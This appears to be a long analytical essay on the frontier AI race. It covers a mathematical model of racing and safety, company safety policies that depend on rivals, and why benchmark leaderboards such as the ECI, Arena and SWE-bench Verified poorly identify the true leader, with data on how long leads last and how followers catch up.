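Developers of self-driving cars must wait for failures on real roads before they can learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects. An AI company that uses its own model for research has fewer such problems because it is the customer and can start the day the model is ready. Its research could therefore speed up long before hospitals or armies change how they work. To turn faster research into national power, the company would still have to get the results into use, or find one of the few uses, such as a cyberattack, that might not require widespread adoption first.

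## The view that the contest for first place creates risk whoever wins

A company may think that a few weeks in first place are worth little and still hurry to get there because it fears falling behind. People who hold a third view think this hurry is the main danger. A company racing to release the best model has less time to test it and more reason to skip precautions, whichever company wins. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

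Governments could feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim, often made by supporters of racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. It argues that racing raises the risk of disaster for the racer too, and makes the other side more likely to race.

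### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. It also chooses how cautious to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Caution slows a team down, so

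score = capability − caution

The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI is safe equals that team's caution, however cautious the other teams are, so a winner with a caution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Building a safe AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival building one is as bad as a disaster.

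Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own caution. Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, they know each other's capability, and enmity is 1. The follower's highest possible score is 1.2, which it gets by taking no precautions. The leader can therefore afford a caution of 0.3, since 1.5 − 0.3 is also 1.2 (a tie counts as a win for the leader). If it were any more careful, the follower could overtake it. So the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would be only 20%. In general,

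leader's caution = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Lower enmity helps because the follower has less reason to gamble. At an enmity of 0.5, the same leader chooses a caution of 0.6. The follower could win by cutting its own caution to 0.3, but that would give it only a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by being less cautious.

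The leader's identity appears nowhere in this formula. If the two teams swapped capabilities, the chance of disaster would be the same.

### What a public ranking does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team then chooses a caution equal to half its capability. A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%, compared with 70% if it knew its rival was close behind. Knowing the rival's capability can also reduce the risk, because a leader that knew it was only 0.3 could take every precaution and still win.

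If the teams know nothing, even about themselves, a small cut in caution makes a team slightly more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway. Each team therefore sets its caution at µ / (enmity × number of teams), where these effects balance. With a µ of 2, an enmity of 1 and two teams, caution is 1, or complete safety.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

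| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper's abstract says that danger increases as teams learn more, which is true of the first row but not the second. The paper later notes that when enmity is low and teams differ little in capability, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself.

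AI companies already test their own models, so a public leaderboard moves them from knowing only their own capabilities towards knowing everyone's. In this model of the race, that can make the race either more or less dangerous. With two bitter rivals, going all the way to full knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. Adding three more teams has a larger effect, raising it from 42% to 67% when everyone has full knowledge.

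Later research complicates the finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can check that the other is also holding back. Armstrong and colleagues similarly acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

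The model also assumes a single race in which the winner takes the whole prize. The contest for the top benchmark spot restarts every few weeks, and the company in second place still has customers. The model therefore fits this contest best if companies see each release as a step towards one final race, as people who expect a decisive strategic advantage do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence about how people behave when they race. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. The experiment tested whether people respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. A game is a poor substitute for a company with safety staff and lawyers, but the result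 resembles the case where each team knows only its own capability and the weaker teams take fewer precautions.

### Lead time

Lead time is how many months a leader could slow down and still be first. If thorough testing of a new model takes three months, a company with a six-month lead can finish the tests, spend another three months fixing the problems it finds, and still release first. A company with a one-month lead has to skip two-thirds of the testing or give up first place.

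A leader that pauses completely loses a month of its lead every month. At half speed, it loses only half a month, so a six-month lead lasts a year.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan for a world in which nobody can stop the race. The most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible, then "burn the lead", meaning that they stop improving their AI and use the time to make it safe. Companies can do this together. Suppose that company A is one month ahead of company B, and B is five months ahead of a careless company C. A can pause alone for one month before B catches up, but if A and B agree to pause together, they have at least five months before C does. Competing for first place therefore wastes time that A and B could have used for safety.

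A leader can only guess its lead time, because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. A company that has a three-month lead but fears it has only one month will probably test as if it had one month. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead it could give up.

Companies sometimes give up some of their lead for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. He estimated that this used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). In November, Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address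 security*).

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies allow them to be less careful if their rivals are. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

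Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains a narrower commitment. It applies to models that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or that help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

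Anthropic also commits that if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment covers a careless rival close behind, the situation that most worries people who hold the third view. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

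Anthropic's reason is that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The race model partly supports this. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, suppose the leader raises its caution from 0.3 to 0.5, which lowers its score to 1.0. The follower can then win with a caution of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90%. But this happens only because the follower is willing to take a 90% risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a caution of 0.5 without giving the follower any reason to overtake it.

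OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's. The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

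A reasonable argument for the clause is that a company may prevent little harm by refusing dangerous help that criminals can already get from another company's model. But if every company is allowed to lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless release can lower standards across the industry. The company that wants to relax its rules also decides whether it has met the conditions for doing so, and even companies trying to be responsible can disagree about what is safe.

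### Leading in order to set norms

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a cautious company can make the whole industry safer by competing at the frontier, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company shows that responsible practices are possible, then uses competition to spread them. For example, when people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

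He says this works better for the leading company but still works somewhat for others. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The argument also involves influence on the law, and Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly safety decisions includes its role in SB 53, a California AI safety law. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

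In the race model, influencing the law could matter more than setting a good example. Suppose a law required both teams to take a caution of at least 0.7. The follower's best score would fall from 1.2 to 0.5, so the leader could take every precaution, scoring 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero, whereas the leader's caution alone would have made things worse.

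But every company can call itself the careful one. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that leaders of AI companies regularly admit that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, and excuse building them by saying they can race more safely than the competition. If three companies each speed up because they think they are the safest, at least two are wrong, and all three have made the race faster.

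Zarkesh (2026), who wrote *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* after almost two years at Anthropic, argues that if employees think their company is better for the world than its rivals, staying ahead looks altruistic and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing it forward as desirable. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Amodei as once saying on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead".

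Zarkesh adds that the argument for leading gives a company a reason to think badly of its rivals, since speeding up is harder to justify if they are careful too. In the race model, thinking worse of rivals corresponds to higher enmity. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, a leader with a 0.3 lead cuts its caution from 0.6 to 0.3.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of a company's caution than its opinion of itself, and Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next model and letting in outside evaluators. Supporting a common rule that weakens a company's own position is a harder test. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic would find this easy, but expects competitive interests to influence every company's preferences. Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text, as a step towards a shared way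 of limiting the pace of development, but noted that OpenAI may favour a limit based on that measure because it would help OpenAI compete.

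## Whether the top-ranked model is really the best

People who hold any of the three views need some way to tell who is ahead, and most use a leaderboard. But the model in first place may have got there by luck or because its developer chose carefully what to submit, and the most capable model may not be on the list. So a company could be racing to close a gap that doesn't exist, or be further behind than it thinks.

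### Luck and the winner's curse

A benchmark is only a sample of the tasks people care about. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 real projects. A model that could solve 75% of all such tasks might solve 73% or 77% of these 500, depending on which tasks were chosen. The typical error is about two points, and it is equally likely to raise or lower a model's score.

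The top-ranked model's score tends to overstate its ability, because models come first partly through luck. Suppose ten models would each solve 75% of all tasks. On average, the highest score among them would be about 78%. With a hundred such models it would be about 80%, though no model is better than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The effect is smaller for real models, because they tend to solve the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so luck separates their scores less.

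Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck adds to the top score on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries on those tasks alone. They did this 5,000 times, each time comparing the winner's score on the draw with its score on the full test. Their estimate of how much luck adds is the average difference, scaled down because a 500-task test is less noisy than a 268-task one.

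The correction lowers the two entries tied for first by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues then estimated a range of plausible ranks for each entry and grouped entries whose ranges overlapped, which put thirteen in the leading tier.

They also found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, usually by less than a point, and that seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven gains aren't necessarily pure luck, because the record each one broke was probably inflated too, which cancels some of the error. The random draws also contained only about half as many tasks as the real test, which probably makes the leaders look less secure than they are. The leading tier had 13 entries with 80% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges, so the exact number means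 little, but there was no clear winner either way.

The other benchmarks varied a great deal:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Estimated inflation (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
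| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |

The two worst benchmarks had just 50 tasks each. Only two of the 14 had a single entry in the leading tier. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, so reducing it on SWE-bench Verified from 0.9 points to 0.1 would take about 40,000 tasks in total.

As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, picked the top-scoring model on one half, and scored it on the other. The two scores differed by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and by 0.73 points after their correction.

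Even a clear win on SWE-bench Verified would not necessarily identify the best model, because each entry combines a model with software that helps it find and edit code. The two tied leaders both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with different software. A third entry with the same model scored 76.8%, 2.4 points lower. Software, settings or luck caused that gap, which is three times the typical gain between successive records in 2025.

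### Three tables, two leaders

The ECI should suffer less from this problem because it combines more than 50 benchmarks, and luck on one can offset luck on another. Even so, its scores did not clearly show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was better in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's recalculation had already reversed their order once, and the order had reversed again by September, according to the scores Epoch AI used in a later analysis.

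| Scores from | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June announcement | 161 | 160 | Fable 5 |
| Later table, with data through June | 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22) | 161.29 (158.43 to 170.30) | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Data from September 1 | 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76) | 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88) | Fable 5 |

The September gap of 0.77 points equals about three weeks of progress at Epoch's latest estimate of 14 points a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the September ranges imply a roughly 60% probability that Fable 5 was the more capable model. Both scores use the same benchmarks, so the errors are probably not fully independent, and the true probability could be somewhat higher.

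Near-ties like this are common at the top. On the September scores, 17 models had taken the top spot since OpenAI's GPT-4 held it in 2023. In 15 of those cases, the new leader's range overlapped the old leader's. Claude 3 Opus, which replaced GPT-4 after its year in first place, beat it by 0.32 points, and both models' ranges were more than six points wide. The two exceptions came in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 took the lead. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

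One model can be better than another even when their ranges overlap. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about three points more than GPT-5.4 Pro and was very probably better, despite the overlap. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, but notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Other rankings don't settle which model is best. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Claude Opus 5 was one point ahead of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol another point behind. On the ECI's September scores, Fable 5 was 0.9 points ahead of Opus 5. Both rankings had the same three models within two points of one another, but each had a different one first.

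It was also somewhat unclear what these scores measured. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 that passed some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, refusals and fallbacks to the older model affected 9% of the tasks. Counting the older model's answers makes sense for measuring what customers get, but not for measuring what Fable 5 itself can do, perhaps to judge how dangerous it would be without the safeguards. This choice can change the score, and a one-point lead could depend on it.

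### Choosing what to submit

Xu and colleagues' correction deals only with luck in the choice of tasks. It assumes that developers enter their models and accept the result, but on Arena some large developers could improve their results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately, then publish the best one's score and withdraw the rest. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited the most. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

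The winner's curse also applies when one company enters many versions of a model. Suppose that Meta's 27 versions were equally good and that each rating had a typical error of 10 points. The highest-rated version would then be rated about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, but 20 extra points could move a model up several places if the ratings above it are close together.

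Privately testing the 27 versions and picking the best one is ordinary product development if they really differ. A lead gained by luck also fades if the chosen version keeps collecting new votes after its release. But an advantage from tuning a model to voters' tastes would remain, because the new voters have those tastes too.

Singh and colleagues found that the largest companies had far more data for such tuning. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena also showed models from OpenAI or Google at a daily rate of up to 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

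To measure the effect of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixes containing different amounts of it. As the Arena share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the model got much better at pleasing Arena voters, but it may not have improved at anything else.

They also found that 205 of the 243 models had quietly disappeared from the contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. About two-thirds of the 205 were open-weight or fully open-source. Their removal affects the remaining models because Arena often compares two models through their results against a third. If few people choose between A and C directly, their relative rating depends on how each did against B, and that rating becomes less reliable once B is gone.

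Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw its own model. That is a reason to read the fairness complaints with some care. But the point about picking the best of many private scores is simple statistics and holds no matter who makes it.

### The Llama 4 episode

A model's high ranking may not apply to the version that the public can download. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place on Arena. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked around 32nd when Arena later added it.

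The public version's ECI results were similar. In Epoch AI's September data, Llama 4 Maverick scores 133.0, almost the same as the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model from the previous December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader when Maverick came out, scores 144.6. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, Meta's public model was about ten months behind it, while the other version was second on the industry's best-known leaderboard. Meta reorganised its AI work within months.

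Arena responded that Meta should have been clearer about customising the experimental version to appeal to voters, and said it would update its policies. It was less accepting of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared later that month. Arena said it had publicly described its private testing since March 2024, that every developer could submit more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could try. But it said it would write a new method for choosing which models to show.

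The third of those replies has some force, because readers learn little from the rating of a prototype that will never be released. But they do learn something from knowing that a published score was the best of 27, just as ten heads in a row is less surprising once you know that a thousand coins were each flipped ten times. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's more recent corrections, such as the one for voters who favour the answer on the left, address a different problem.

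### Models that outsiders cannot test

Everything so far concerns models that people outside the company can try. A company can also have a better model that it hasn't released, and even careful study of public test results wouldn't reveal it.

From February to June 2026, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models but had not yet released Fable 5, and OpenAI held the top spot on the ECI throughout. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead in early February with a score of 156.2 on the September scale, compared with Fable 5's 162.5. If Anthropic's February model was already as good as Fable 5, the real leader was about six points ahead of the public one, a gap equal to more than five months of progress.

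That is probably an upper limit, since Anthropic may have improved the model between February and June. OpenAI may also have had a stronger model in development. So nobody outside the two companies can say which was ahead that spring.

The top-ranked model can also be temporarily unavailable to customers. When Fable 5 took first place in June, Anthropic had just suspended all customer access to it after a US government directive, as ProPakistani reported at the time.

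A customer needs to know the best model on sale, but someone worried about a decisive strategic advantage needs to know the best model any company has, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research. The top spot on a public benchmark is a fairly good guide to the first and a poor guide to the second, and it becomes a worse guide to the second when companies hold models back for longer.

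### What rankings can show

Rankings identify the leading group much more reliably than the single best model. In November 2026, the ECI, the Artificial Analysis index and the GDPx benchmark did not all rank the same model first, but each put either Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Xu and colleagues could not separate the best 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified, but they could divide the full list of 173 into 15 tiers, so the test distinguishes strong entries from weak ones.

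Large gaps are also trustworthy. If the record that Bogaart and colleagues reported for Fable 5.2 is about as uncertain as the September scores, its five-point lead implies about a 97% chance that it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 60% for Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 Pro. Rank alone therefore doesn't show whether a lead is solid or meaningless. Long-run trends are reliable too, because they barely change if two models near the top swap places.

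A bare list of ranks for public models would not be hard to improve. Epoch could declare a new leader only when the method Barry describes gives the new model a high probability of being better. Testers could run the leading models, in the exact versions customers get, on new tasks that no developer has seen. Private tasks would make it harder to tune a model to the test, though they would not remove the winner's curse.

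The benchmark tasks need checking first. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on the other four. A larger set of flawed tasks would make scores more precise, but the scores still wouldn't measure the intended ability.

Even with perfect tests, people would have to agree on what "best" means. Kan and colleagues chose the fields in GDPx because they expect frontier models to matter most there, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Someone who cares about dangerous capabilities would choose different tasks and might get a different leader. Comparing unreleased models is harder still, because competing companies would have to let the same outsiders test their best models at about the same time.

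## How long leads last and how followers catch up

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the longest lead on record, topping the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held first place between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

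The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that either GPT-4 was such an outlier that rivals needed a year to match it, or competition has become much fiercer since. Both are probably true, but more frequent releases matter too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of large language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning, and agents. The average time between the leading companies' releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. A model now tends to hold first place for about seven weeks, so it loses the lead at about the time the next big release arrives.

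First place has kept changing hands since June 2026. Fable 5 took it from GPT-5.5 Pro that month by less than a point, Fable 5.1 took the lead on September 1, and GPT-6 Astra held the record by October. At that point, Mantell and Stewart found five models from three companies within three points: Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.1 at 166. Fable 5.2 then led alone for about a week in November before GPT-6.2 Astra tied it.

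Arena's record can change even faster. According to *The November Revolution* (2026), Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, set a record rating of 1,483 in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 beat it with 1,501 within a day. On the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro held the lead that week until Gemini 3 passed it.

### How long a company keeps the lead

*Arena AI Model ELO History* charts Arena ratings with one line per company. Each line follows the company's highest-rated flagship model, so a company that replaces its own leader keeps its place. Epoch AI's data includes developers and release dates, so the ECI can be charted the same way. This table runs from the first reasoning models to the release of Fable 5.

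| Company in first place | From | Until | Days | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

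Twelve models led during these 21 months, but in seven of the eleven changes of leader OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI held first place for 590 of the 635 days (93%). Google took the lead twice and lost it about three weeks later each time.

These figures depend somewhat on the version of the scores. Epoch AI's scores from the end of 2025 had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, which would extend Google's second lead. Its scores from May 2026 had Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, which would give Google another two weeks in the lead in February and March. Even if we count both periods as Google leads, OpenAI led 82% of the time.

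The lead moved between companies four times in the 21 months before Fable 5 and three times in the five months that followed, going to Anthropic in June, OpenAI by October, and Anthropic again in November. OpenAI's long run in first place didn't stop Anthropic from overtaking it. However, every ECI leader since 2023 has been American.

### How far behind the followers are

Estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from about two months to ten. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3.5 months (with a range of 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points, for the year so far.

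That increase is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Four months is within the earlier range, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates. The first averaged over score levels that open-weight models had already reached, while the second averaged over days. The gap also varies widely over time. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leader at the time, so the gap was zero until o1-mini came out.

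Open-weight models lag about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't easily obtain, as on public ones. In the spring of 2026, they were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. This is probably because their developers tune them harder for public tests. Epoch AI suspects the same and says its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

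Private tests may exaggerate the gap too. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the models' scores. But some newer tests also show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, 14 months after its release. The Chinese lag was longer than the open-weight lag, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in the early years, and partly because Epoch used a stricter rule for the Chinese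 comparison, counting two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other.

As with GLM-5.2, the lag of Kimi K3, an open-weight model Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, depends on the method used to calculate it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculated the lag in two ways on each of two indexes. The first uses the release dates of the American leaders that scored just below and just above Kimi K3. The second fits smooth trend lines to the best American and Chinese scores and measures the distance between the lines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a third index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time.

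| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest American leaders | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Days since a closed model reached the same score | 3.1 |
| ECI | Nearest American leaders | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 |

The two main indexes disagree because Kimi K3 was better at some things than others. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3. The ECI includes very hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot chose to publish results also favoured Kimi K3, since 24 tested agents or vision and none tested advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable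 5 on 12.

### How eight points can equal four months

Epoch AI's estimates for early 2026 seem to contradict each other. They put the gap at 8 points and at four months, but at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI also measured, 8 points would take almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. Epoch fits the ECI many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these fits, so a model that is probably slightly worse can still count as having caught up. If Epoch instead required a higher score than the leader's, the average lag would be six months. The two-month difference corresponds to about 2.3 points at the average pace, so the looser definition in effect adds about that much to followers' scores.

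The remaining difference comes from the frontier's uneven progress. In Epoch's May scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later in April 2026, had 159.4. At 14 points a year, that 7.8-point gap equals 6.6 months. But the frontier had passed 151.6 only 5.1 months earlier, in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it from about 150 to 153.5 in one day.

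### How followers catch up

Followers have several ways to reach the leader's level without repeating all of its work, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assesses how much each one helps. The simplest is to copy a method. Once a leader shows that something works, others know it is worth trying, even if the leader publishes few details. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about four months after o1's release. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

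But copying takes time and computing power. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai's models) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them from doing research. Leaders can also copy followers, which is easy when followers publish their methods and weights.

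A follower can also train on a leader's answers, a practice often called distillation. It sends many requests to the stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, and Epoch says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

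Distillation passes on some abilities much better than others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at any one time.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled model | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled model | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
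| Distilled model | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model is less than five points behind R1 on mathematics and more than 22 points behind on science. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would think it had almost caught up. This may be one reason followers look closer on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch's rough guess is that distillation lets a follower match a leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The follower still has to train its model by trial and error on realistic tasks. A leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

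Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them. For example, researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, which pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch thinks higher pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. There is little evidence that these moves help followers more than they help leaders.

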